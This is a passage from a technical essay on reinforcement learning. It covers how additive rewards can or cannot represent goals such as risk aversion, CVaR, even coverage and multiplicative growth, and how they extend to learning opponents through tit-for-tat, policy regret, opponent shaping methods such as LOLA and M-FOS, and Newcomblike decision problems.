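Another way to discourage risk is to score an agent by the mean of its total reward minus λ times the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose a fair coin decides the first reward. If the agent remembers the result, it has four deterministic policies.

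| Choice after a 0 | Choice after a 1 | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Choosing the opposite of the coin scores 1 whatever λ is, and always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ, so the agent needs to remember the coin when λ exceeds 2. Randomising doesn't help an agent without memory, because it only adds variance.

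If the state includes the coin, an additive reward can make the right policy the best one and even put all four policies in the right order. For example, suppose choosing 1 gives a reward of 2 after a 0 and −1 after a 1, while choosing 0 always gives a reward of 0. The expected returns of the four policies, in the order of the table, are then 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

But the reward fails for policies that randomise. Suppose the agent tosses a second coin to decide between always choosing 1 and always choosing 0. The total is now 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.5. With λ = 3 the score is −0.5, lower than the score of either policy in the mixture. The expected reward of an even mixture is always halfway between the expected rewards of its two components. So no reward can reproduce the whole ranking, even one that depends on the entire history.

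Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal indifference and say that augmenting the state overcomes it. This is true for the best policy, which their example was about. But the variance penalty also violates independence, and adding memory to the state cannot fix that.

There is reason to doubt that a variance penalty describes anyone's real goal. With λ = 3, a coin toss that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails scores −0.25, while getting nothing for certain scores 0, so the penalty favours turning down a free chance to win. Maximising the expected value of a concave utility function that increases with the total would never lead to this choice, and it satisfies independence. Such a function can usually express a dislike of risk, and additive rewards can then represent the goal if the agent remembers the total so far.

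### Keeping a running total

When rewards are not discounted, optimizing a utility of the total reward requires remembering only the total so far. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call this number the "stock" in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, and let the designer choose its starting value. Including it in the state is called stock augmentation, a technique that Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011.

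Suppose an agent has to collect exactly three apples. The stock starts at −3, each apple adds 1, and the goal is to finish with the stock as close to 0 as possible. The telescoping reward is 1 for each of the first three apples, which bring the stock closer to 0, and −1 for each further apple. The same trained agent can collect two apples if the stock starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong.

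If rewards are discounted, the update is

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent starts with a stock of −3. After it receives a reward of 1, its new stock is (−3 + 1)/0.9, or about −2.2. The agent is 2 short of its target when measured in first-step rewards, but a second-step reward counts for only 0.9 times as much, so it would need about 2.2 on that step to make up the difference. Dividing by γ at each step accounts for the discounting, so the agent doesn't need to track how many steps have passed.

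Ávila Pires and colleagues work with the whole probability distribution of returns and ask which goals an agent can optimise one step at a time. Two conditions are necessary. First, if one plan is at least as good as another in every situation chance might produce, it must also be at least as good before chance decides. The expectation of any function of the total satisfies this condition, but the variance penalty does not. With λ = 3, always choosing 1 scores higher than always choosing 0, yet replacing half of an "always 0" lottery with "always 1" lowers the score from −0.25 to −0.5. Second, multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a preference. This excludes some goals that only count returns above a fixed level. If the level is 1, returns of 1.05 and 2 are equally good, but multiplying both by 0.9 leaves only the second above it.

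These conditions are sufficient when the task must end within a fixed number of steps. Tasks that can go on forever need a further condition. For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait, and its goal is to maximise the probability that its discounted return is above 0. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability, because the reward will still be positive however much it has been discounted. But an agent that reasons this way at every step waits forever and gets nothing. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule out such failures by requiring that a small change in the returns can change the score only by a proportionally small amount. They don't know whether a weaker requirement would be enough.

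They also report Marthe and colleagues' result that, in tasks of fixed length without discounting, step-by-step methods can optimise only linear and exponential utilities of the total if the state doesn't include the stock. These are the utilities for which the total so far never affects the choice between gambles.

### The worst cases

Safety engineers and investors often care especially about the worst outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst cases, which make up a chosen fraction of all cases. If a policy's return is equally likely to be 0, 4, 6 or 10, its CVaR for the worst half is 2, the average of 0 and 4.

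Bäuerle and Ott showed how to maximise CVaR with a stock. The designer picks a target and penalises the agent for falling short of it, but gives no bonus for exceeding it. When CVaR is the average of the worst half of returns, the score is the target minus twice the expected shortfall. With a target of 4 in the example, only the return of 0 falls short, so the expected shortfall is 1 and the score is 4 − 2 = 2. With a target of 10, the expected shortfall is 5 and the score is 0. No target scores higher than 2, which is the CVaR. For each target, the agent has the ordinary problem of maximising the expected utility of its total, and the designer can search over targets for the best result.

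However, the best target depends on the available returns, so a designer cannot choose it before knowing the environment. It also differs between policies, which again breaks independence. A policy with a certain return of 2 has a CVaR of 2, the same as the policy above. If a coin toss decides which of the two to follow, the return is 0 in one-eighth of all cases and 2 in another three-eighths. These cases make up the worst half, and their average return is 1.5. A mixture of two equally good policies is therefore worse than either. The method finds a policy with the highest CVaR, but no single reward ranks all policies by their CVaR.

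One can also maximise the average of the best outcomes, which suits a search where failures do little harm. Ávila Pires and colleagues mention a program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices. Its users can discard the bad algorithms, so one exceptional result is worth more than many decent ones.

### Other rules for combining rewards

One can keep the reward and change the rule that combines it over time, instead of designing a new reward. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that many rules besides the sum can be computed one reward at a time. The discounted sum is the current reward plus γ times the discounted sum of the rest. Similarly, the discounted maximum is the larger of the current reward and γ times the discounted maximum of the rest.

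Other rules require keeping two or more numbers and combining them at the end. The range is calculated from the largest and smallest rewards, and the mean from the sum and the number of steps. The same approach works for the variance of the rewards within a history and for the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average gains with their volatility. (This variance measures how much rewards differ from step to step, whereas the earlier penalty was for uncertainty about the total.) Drug designers may care about the best compound they find, and network engineers about the slowest link on a route. Tang and colleagues adapted several standard learning algorithms to such rules and tested them on tasks that included managing an investment portfolio.

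A rule that can score a finished history step by step doesn't always let an agent choose actions by comparing future rewards alone. Suppose the agent has received a reward of 0 and wants the highest possible mean. It can finish with one reward of 5 or with ten rewards of 4. The first ending has the higher mean by itself, but with the initial 0 included, the means are 2.5 and about 3.6, so the second ending is better. The sum and the maximum avoid this problem in a deterministic environment, because adding an earlier reward never makes the better of two endings the worse one.

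Chance creates a problem even when the goal is the maximum reward. Suppose an agent that wants the highest expected maximum can choose between a guaranteed reward of 6 and an equal chance of 0 or 10.

| Best reward so far | Expected maximum with the certain 6 | Expected maximum with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |

If its best reward so far is 0, the agent should take the certain 6, but if it is 4, the agent should gamble, because it keeps the 4 even if it loses. A policy that sees only the current state can't do both. According to Tang and colleagues, Quah and Quek's 2006 method mistakenly swapped the expectation and the maximum. In this example, it would value the gamble at 5, the larger of the 4 and the gamble's average of 5, and choose the certain 6. Later researchers corrected the mistake by adding information about the past to the state. Here the state needs only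 the best reward so far, and the agent receives the telescoping reward whenever it beats that record.

So for a single history, a new rule often does the same work as a larger state with an ordinary sum. It can be much more convenient, since the designer of the drug search can keep each compound's measured quality as its reward. (People who judge an experience by its peak and its end also seem to use a rule other than the sum.)

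### Even coverage

Some goals are about how often the agent visits each state. Suppose a patrol robot chooses each hour between the north and south banks of a river, and its owner wants it to split its time evenly. As with the promise to take the quiet road half the time, no fixed reward makes an even split the only best choice, because expected return is linear in the visit frequencies. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses this linearity to prove that, for some goals, no reward gives even the same best policies. Its example is maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly the visits are spread.

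They study the wider class of convex MDPs, in which the agent minimises a convex function of its visit frequencies. A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points is never higher than the same mixture of its values at those points. These problems include exploration, constrained goals, imitating an expert by matching how often the expert visits each state, and learning a varied set of skills.

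Zahavy and colleagues solve these problems as a game between two algorithms. The first sets the rewards, and the second searches for a policy that maximises them. In one version, the first algorithm bases each reward on how much another visit would raise the penalty, given the average visit frequencies so far.

For the patrol robot, let the penalty be the sum of the squares of the two frequencies, which is smallest when both are ½. Each reward is then −2 times the corresponding frequency.

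| Round | Rewards (north, south) | Robot's choice | Average frequencies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | North | 1, 0 |
| 2 | −2, 0 | South | ½, ½ |
| 3 | −1, −1 | North (a tie) | ⅔, ⅓ |
| 4 | −1⅓, −⅔ | South | ½, ½ |

Each policy sends the robot to only one bank, but the average of the policies approaches an even split. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the error after K rounds is at most a constant divided by √K. Any algorithm that solves ordinary reinforcement learning problems can choose the policies. This is the sense of "enough" in the paper's title. In every round the agent maximises an additive reward, but that reward depends on what the agent did in earlier rounds, so it helps the agent reach the goal without representing it.

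The owner could also add a record of past visits to the state and reward the robot for going to whichever bank it has visited less. This goal is slightly different because Zahavy and colleagues measure expected frequencies. A robot that tosses a coin on its first day and then patrols the same bank forever spends half its time on each bank in expectation. The owner of a large fleet might be happy with that, but the owner of a single robot would always have one bank unguarded. With a record of visits, she can reward even coverage within each history, which is compatible with independence.

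If she does care about expected frequencies, her goal violates independence in the opposite direction from the variance penalty. Under even coverage, a mixture of two policies is better than both of them, whereas under the penalty it was worse than both.

### Products and growth

Populations and investments grow by multiplication. Suppose that each year a fraction g of a plant's seeds germinates and the rest stay dormant. In a good year, a germinated seed produces four new seeds, and in a bad year it produces none. Dormant seeds always survive. Good and bad years are equally likely, and each year affects all the seeds alike. The number of seeds is therefore multiplied by 1 + 3g in a good year and by 1 − g in a bad one.

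The average factor is 1 + g, which is largest when every seed germinates. The expected number of seeds then doubles every year, reaching 1,024 times the original number after ten years. But a single bad year kills them all, so the plant's line has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten years. If a third of the seeds germinate each year, the number of seeds doubles in a good year and falls by a third in a bad one. Five good years and five bad ones, in any order, then multiply the number of seeds by about 4.2. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging, and desert plants whose seeds germinate in different years are a standard example.

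The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each year's reward can be the logarithm of that year's growth factor. The expected reward per year is ½ log(1 + 3g) + ½ log(1 − g), which is largest when g = ⅓. This is an ordinary additive Markov reward with no discounting.

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum and keeps individual histories in the same order, since the larger product also has the larger logarithm, but it can change the order of gambles. Letting all the seeds germinate gives the highest expected number of seeds, but someone who wants the highest expected logarithm of that number should let only a third germinate. Maximizing the expected logarithm reflects one particular attitude to risk, and nobody has to adopt it just because growth is multiplicative.

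Nor are logarithms needed to compute the value step by step. If u is the final product minus 1, then putting a year with growth factor m in front of a history changes u to

(m − 1) + m × u.

This is again a reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. The factor exceeds 1 in good years, which Pitis allows but Bowling and colleagues don't. The exponential utility of deliveries works in much the same way, with a factor of ½ for each delivery.

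The best argument for the logarithm is that if the same kind of risk recurs independently for long enough, the strategy with the highest expected logarithm will almost certainly end up ahead of any fixed strategy with a lower one. This explains why natural selection might favour bet-hedging even though it lowers the expected number of seeds. The argument is less persuasive for someone who faces the risk only a few times and values twice as many seeds twice as much.

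Extinction is also a problem, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. If minus infinity were allowed as a reward, even the smallest chance of extinction would outweigh any gain, which violates continuity just as a strict priority for safety does.

Taking logarithms of the rewards also does not help someone who wants to maximise the logarithm of a sum. If a worker earns 1 and then 3, the logarithm of the total is log 4, but the logarithms of the two payments add up to log 3. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can turn a return into its logarithm when γ is at least 0.5. A worker with this goal needs to keep track of the total so far.

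The answer also depends on whether the agent is the plant's line or a single seed. The line can choose g = ⅓ deterministically, but a single seed can only germinate or stay dormant, so each seed would have to germinate with probability ⅓ to produce the right fraction. No fixed reward makes that the only best policy. Suppose we measure a seed's success by its share of next year's seeds relative to its share now. Germinating then gives 4/2 = 2 in a good year and 0 in a bad one, for an average of 1. Staying dormant gives ½ in a good year and 1/(⅔) = 1½ in a bad one, which also averages 1. The options tie only because exactly a third of the other seeds germinate. If more of them did, staying dormant would be better, so each seed's reward depends on the policy that all the seeds follow.

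## Can additive rewards handle other agents who learn from what they have seen?

Two delivery robots that share a loading bay affect each other's success, as seeds do. Unlike seeds, the robots can also watch each other, and each can treat the other tomorrow according to what it saw today.

As long as the other robot responds only to past actions, adding those actions to the state still works. Each combination of moves then keeps the same reward, and the transitions account for retaliation, because a selfish move leads to a state where less reward is available.

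### Tit-for-tat as a two-state environment

Suppose that every morning, each robot either clears its packaging from the bay (cooperates) or leaves it there (defects). If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A robot gets a higher reward that morning by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

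The other robot plays tit-for-tat, cooperating on the first morning and then copying our robot's previous move. Our robot's last move determines what the other robot will do today, so a state with this one bit is enough.

| Other robot's move today | Our robot's move | Our reward | Other robot's move tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | Defect | 5 | Defect |
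| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | Cooperate |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | Defect |

A different opponent might need more states and would change the last column, but the rewards would stay the same.

This is an ordinary MDP, so at least one deterministic policy is optimal. From the first morning, such policies can produce only three behaviours, with these returns:

- always cooperating: 3/(1 − γ)
- always defecting: 5 + γ/(1 − γ)
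- alternating, starting with a defection: 5/(1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Always cooperating earns at least as much as always defecting once γ reaches ½. The lecture notes *Game Theory* make the same comparison with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 and also get ½. With our payoffs, however, alternating between defecting and cooperating earns more than either at γ = ½. The robot should always defect when γ is below ¼ and alternate when γ is between ¼ and 2/3. Cooperating earns at least as much as alternating when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, so always cooperating is the best policy once γ reaches 2/3. A patient robot thus cooperates with tit-for-tat even though the table includes no reward for fairness or kindness.

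### Leaving out the last move

Now suppose our robot keeps no record of its last move, so it can only cooperate with some fixed probability p. With γ = 0.5, its return is 6 + p − p², which is 6 for always cooperating, 6 for always defecting and 6.25 for tossing a coin. Alternating would give 6.67, but the robot can't alternate without remembering what it did. Randomising helps here because the robot can't see the state.

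The omission is more harmful when the robot has to learn. Q-learning estimates the value of a move as its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next move. If every morning looks the same, the second term is identical for both moves, so they differ only in immediate reward, which is always 1 or 2 higher for defecting. The robot therefore learns to defect and ends up with about 1 per morning, even with γ = 0.9. The environment also seems to the robot to change for no reason, since defecting gave 5 at first and now gives 1.

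The estimates are correct when the state includes the last move. At γ = 0.9, defecting once and then cooperating again is worth 5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, slightly less than the 30 for cooperating throughout.

### Long memories and hidden ones

An opponent that responds to the last ten rounds may require over a million states, one for each sequence of joint moves, although many sequences can often share a state. An opponent that defects forever after our first defection can be responding to a move arbitrarily far back, but its state needs only one bit, which records whether we have ever defected.

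An opponent that is learning is harder to include in the state. Its next move may depend on thousands of numbers inside a neural network, which its whole experience has shaped and our robot usually can't see. Without these numbers, the environment is non-stationary, meaning the same action in what looks like the same state has different consequences over time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the difficulty as mutual, because a change in one agent's strategy changes the best strategy for the others. If the opponent follows a fixed learning rule, including its internal numbers in the state removes the non-stationarity in principle, but our robot then has to infer most of the state.

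An agent may be unable to learn even when the state is small and visible. Convergence results for algorithms such as Q-learning assume that the agent can keep trying every action in every state. A robot that defects can discover that its opponent never forgives, but it can't go back to the state before it defected and try cooperating.

### Regret about what would have happened

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best fixed action would have earned. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) pointed out that the usual regret calculation makes little sense when the opponent adapts.

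To calculate ordinary regret, one keeps the opponent's recorded moves and changes only the learner's own. Policy regret instead compares the learner with what would have happened if it had played the other action from the start and the opponent had responded to that. If rₜ is the reward in round t as a function of all the learner's actions so far, x₁, x₂ and so on are the actions it took, and y is a fixed alternative, then

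ordinary regret = max over y of Σ [rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)],

policy regret = max over y of Σ [rₜ(y, …, y) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)].

Against tit-for-tat, over 100 mornings without discounting, the two measures give opposite verdicts.

| Behaviour | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The defecting robot has no ordinary regret because, after the first morning, it faced an opponent that defected, and cooperating with such an opponent earns 0. But its own behaviour made the opponent defect. The cooperating robot has a large ordinary regret because it could have earned 500 by defecting against an opponent that kept cooperating, but tit-for-tat would never have kept cooperating with a defector. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether a learner with no policy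 regret must also have no ordinary regret. The cooperating robot is a counterexample, since it has no policy regret but a large ordinary regret.

Arora and colleagues also describe how an algorithm could exploit the ordinary definition of regret. It could find and repeat an action that the opponent always punishes in the next round, whatever the algorithm does then. Every alternative would look equally bad, so the algorithm would have almost no regret even though it had learned nothing about acting well.

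No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Any learner must choose some action in the first round with a positive probability p. An opponent can impose no loss in that round, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner chose that action, whatever it does next, and no loss otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing a different action would have incurred no loss. For example, a learner that first tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions has an expected loss of (T − 1)/2. Its ordinary regret is 0, since no later choice could have changed the outcome. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses the same construction with whole policies in place of single actions.

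The opponent in this proof has unbounded memory in that it never forgets the first move, but that move is a single bit, so a Markov reward can easily represent the problem. The theorem establishes a limit on what an agent can learn from experience, but it doesn't show that additive rewards fail to describe what the agent wants.

If the opponent's response depends only on the current action and the previous m, a learner can do much better by repeating each action for a block of rounds and learning from the average loss. Only the first m rounds of a block (just the first round against tit-for-tat) can reflect what the learner did before it. Longer blocks make the average a better estimate of the loss from repeating the action forever, but they leave fewer chances to switch actions. By balancing the two, Arora and colleagues obtained a policy regret of order T^(2/3) for choices among a fixed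 number of actions. With two actions, m = 1, a million rounds and losses between 0 and 1, this gives blocks of about 47 rounds and a regret of at most about 43,000, or 4% of the largest possible loss. For choices from a continuous range, their bounds are weaker, of order T^(3/4) for linear losses and T^(4/5) for convex ones.

Arora and colleagues didn't know whether these rates were the best possible. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) obtained a rate of about √T, with a matching lower bound, in a different setting where the opponent responds to the learner's recent policies and the learner sees only part of the state. The result requires that small changes in policy produce only small changes in the response, and that the learner's observations reveal enough about the hidden state. These conditions let the learner fit a model of the world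 and the opponent, and use it to predict responses to policies it hasn't tried. The result also extends to opponents who never completely forget, if the influence of past policies fades geometrically, which rules out an opponent that punishes the first move forever.

### Anticipating the opponent's next lesson

In work on regret bounds, the opponent's memory is an obstacle. An agent can also use that memory by acting so that the opponent learns behavior that benefits the agent, which is called opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called LOLA.

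Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction increases V₁, treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the return it will get after the opponent's next learning step. If each policy has only one number, its update is

change in θ₁ = δ [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂],

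where δ is the agent's step size and η is the opponent's.

Suppose our robot cooperates with probability x after the other robot cooperates and otherwise defects, while the other robot cooperates with probability y every morning. If we use the payoffs above and take long-run averages for simplicity, our robot's value is V₁ = 1 + 4y − xy − xy² and the other robot's is V₂ = 1 + 4xy − y − xy². If x and y are both ½, our robot can calculate its update in four steps.

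1. With y fixed, raising x lowers our robot's average reward at a rate of 0.75, because it gives up chances to exploit the other robot.
2. The other robot is about to raise y by 0.5η, since our robot already returns some of its cooperation.
3. Raising x would make that increase larger, at a rate of 3η.
4. Each unit of increase in y is worth 3 to our robot.

Steps 3 and 4 together contribute 9η, so the total is −0.75 + 9η. A naive learner uses only the −0.75, so it reciprocates less. With η = 0.1, the total is 0.15, so a LOLA agent reciprocates more. If the other robot learned more slowly, with η below 1/12, LOLA would also favour reciprocating less. V₁ and V₂ are still ordinary sums or averages of rewards. LOLA changes the point in the opponent's learning at which our robot evaluates its return.

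Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each agent's policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs with γ = 0.96, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round, and pairs of LOLA agents with −1.06. The LOLA agents' policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

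The original version of LOLA needs to know the opponent's policy. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating it from behaviour in the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that estimated them.

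*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists other limitations of LOLA: it assumes a particular learning rule, depends on noisy second derivatives and considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning. Two LOLA agents also misjudge each other because each assumes that the other is naive, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour. This can be disastrous in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both get −100 if neither swerves. In later tests in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96, apparently because each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve.

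### A whole match as one step

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, optimises over a longer horizon by treating a whole match as a single step of a larger game. The state of this "meta-game" is the players' current policies, and the agent's action is its policy for the next match. The agent's reward is its return from that match, and it maximises the expected sum of these returns over many matches. If the opponent's learning rule depends only on the current policies, the meta-game is an MDP. The opponent's learning, which made the original environment non-stationary, is part of the meta-game's transition probabilities.

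In the prisoner's dilemma, the state is ten probabilities of cooperating, five for each player. Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, started with random policies, and averaged rewards over 100 rounds of learning.

| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
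| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner would have done better against M-FOS by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between defecting and a policy that made cooperation worthwhile again. The result against LOLA is less robust because it came from training M-FOS with a genetic algorithm. Another standard training method gave −1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA, close to mutual cooperation.

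When the opponent is a neural network, reading its parameters is less practical. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes two versions of the meta-game, one whose state contains the policies themselves and one that uses records of past play when these reveal enough about the policies. Lu and colleagues used records of past play in the Coin Game, where M-FOS scored 44.26 and a standard learner scored −24.62.

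Rewards are still additive in the meta-game. The agent gets one reward per match and maximises the expected sum of these rewards. M-FOS and the naive learner have the same payoffs but sum them over different periods. The naive learner maximises its return from one match against a fixed opponent, while M-FOS maximises its total return over all the matches in which the opponent is learning.

However, the discount factor may no longer be constant from round to round. In one version of the experiment, Lu and colleagues discounted by 0.96 per round within a match and by 0.99 per match. The 51st round of the first match therefore had a weight of about 0.13, while the first round of the second match had a weight of 0.99. The sum is a standard discounted return only if each match counts as one step.

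### When everyone is shaping everyone else

The meta-game is an ordinary single-agent problem only if the other players' learning rules stay fixed. If those players are also learning to shape their opponents, the meta-game becomes non-stationary too. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by first training M-FOS against naive learners, then gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain why this sequence can produce cooperation. An agent trained against naive learners discovers extortion, a strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, in which one player makes cooperation the other's best response but keeps most of the benefit. When two extorting agents play each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and with further training both learn to cooperate.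 Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. In those groups, no agent could see another learn within the period over which its rewards were summed, so it couldn't discover that its behaviour affected what others learned.

The same analysis explains LOLA's success in the prisoner's dilemma. A LOLA agent predicts a few of its opponent's learning steps, which leads it to try to shape the opponent, but the predicted opponent is still enough like the other LOLA agent to resist extortion. When Meulemans and colleagues had the agents predict 20 steps, the predicted opponent became too easy to influence, so both agents tried to extort each other and did badly.

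Their own method also corrects how agents assign credit for shaping an opponent's learning. Learners typically update after a batch of B games, so an action in one game has only about 1/B of the influence on the update. But the updated policy affects all B games in the next batch. An agent that counts only the later rewards in its own game therefore misses most of the benefit of influencing the opponent. In mixed groups using neural networks with long memories, agents trained with the correction cooperated with each other, while those trained with M-FOS's update rule defected.

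Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without an explicit meta-game, using a standard algorithm that maximises each agent's own expected return. Their agents played half of their 100-round games against other learning agents and half against players with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents had to work out whom they were facing from the opponent's moves and adjust within the game. This made them open to extortion by agents whose parameters changed more slowly, and when agents tried to extort each other, they again ended up cooperating. The agents ended up defecting if they could see who their opponent was or never met the fixed players.

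A shaping method can also put the relevant history into the learning signal for each step. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a formula from Duque and colleagues that uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. The signal is the agent's own advantage plus a second term, which multiplies a constant, the other agent's advantage, and a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. Suppose an action's advantage is −0.5 for the agent and 1 for the other agent, and the constant is 0.5. If the discounted sum is 2, the signal is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, which encourages the action. If the sum is −2, the signal is −1.5, which discourages it. The agent therefore reciprocates both good and bad treatment, and it needs to remember only one running total.

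More recently, in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to discover the learning rule itself. Once trained, the rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and experience of play, not the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule. It ranked first by average normalised score in a tournament covering the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, the Coin Game and two other games. Training maximises a weighted sum of the agent's expected returns over 100 matches. Each of the first eleven policies counts about 16 times as much as each of the last fifty, which encourages the agent to learn quickly. This objective is additive but not always selfish. When the rule plays against itself, as it does in 40% of the initial training, each copy gets credit for the average of both players' returns. Its cooperation with copies of itself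 is therefore weaker evidence than the results of Weis and colleagues that self-interested agents will learn to cooperate.

In all these experiments, the opponent learns from past matches. Lu and colleagues also tested an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and works out its best response before the match begins. M-FOS still extorted it, scoring −0.71 on average. The additive form can handle this opponent because choosing a policy is an action in the meta-game, so the opponent is still responding to something the agent has done.

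## What happens when others respond to the policy rather than to the actions?

When an opponent adapts from one match to the next, an agent can treat its choice of policy as a move that the opponent responds to. Most learning algorithms instead estimate the value of each action separately, which can lead to poor choices when others know the policy and respond to it before the agent acts.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car. Its developers let it choose randomly each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Suppose the careful days go better, because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. The company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these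 cars never take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys become much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

The experiment correctly compared careful and aggressive days for a car that does both. It couldn't show what would happen if the car's policy changed and everyone knew about the change.

### The policy as an input

In a Newcomblike decision process (NDP), the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend on the policy as well as the state and the action. The same action in the same state can therefore have different results for an agent that chooses it 10% of the time and one that chooses it 90% of the time. An NDP also defines results for actions that the policy never takes, such as a single aggressive manoeuvre by a car with a reputation for caution.

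*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) has a similar definition, in which the environment contains "dependants", whose policies are functions of the agent's policy.

Bell and colleagues mostly assume that a small change in the policy changes the environment's response only slightly. This assumption guarantees that a best policy exists. Without it, an action's reward could grow with the probability of choosing it and then drop to zero at certainty, so the agent could always do better by moving a little closer to certainty. They consider the assumption realistic because even someone who has the agent's source code may have to estimate its probabilities by running it many times.

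### Death in Damascus and Newcomb's problem

In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, Death will come for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting what you will do, and you survive only if you are in the other one.

In the NDP version, Death knows your policy but not how your coin will land. If you stay with probability p, Death goes to Damascus with probability p. Survival is worth 10, so staying earns 10(1 − p) on average and fleeing earns 10p. The value of the policy is

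p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

The policy's value is 0 if you always stay or always flee, and it peaks at 5 when p = ½, where you are equally likely to do either. No fixed rewards for the two actions can produce this ranking of policies, because they would make the policy's value a straight line in p, which can't have its only peak in the middle. Unlike in an MDP, every best policy here randomises, because an action's value depends on how likely the agent was to choose it.

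Tossing the coin helps only if you do it after Death has read your policy. If you toss it beforehand and commit to the city it selects, Death will be waiting there.

NDPs take their name from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected you to one-box, and left it empty if he expected you to two-box.

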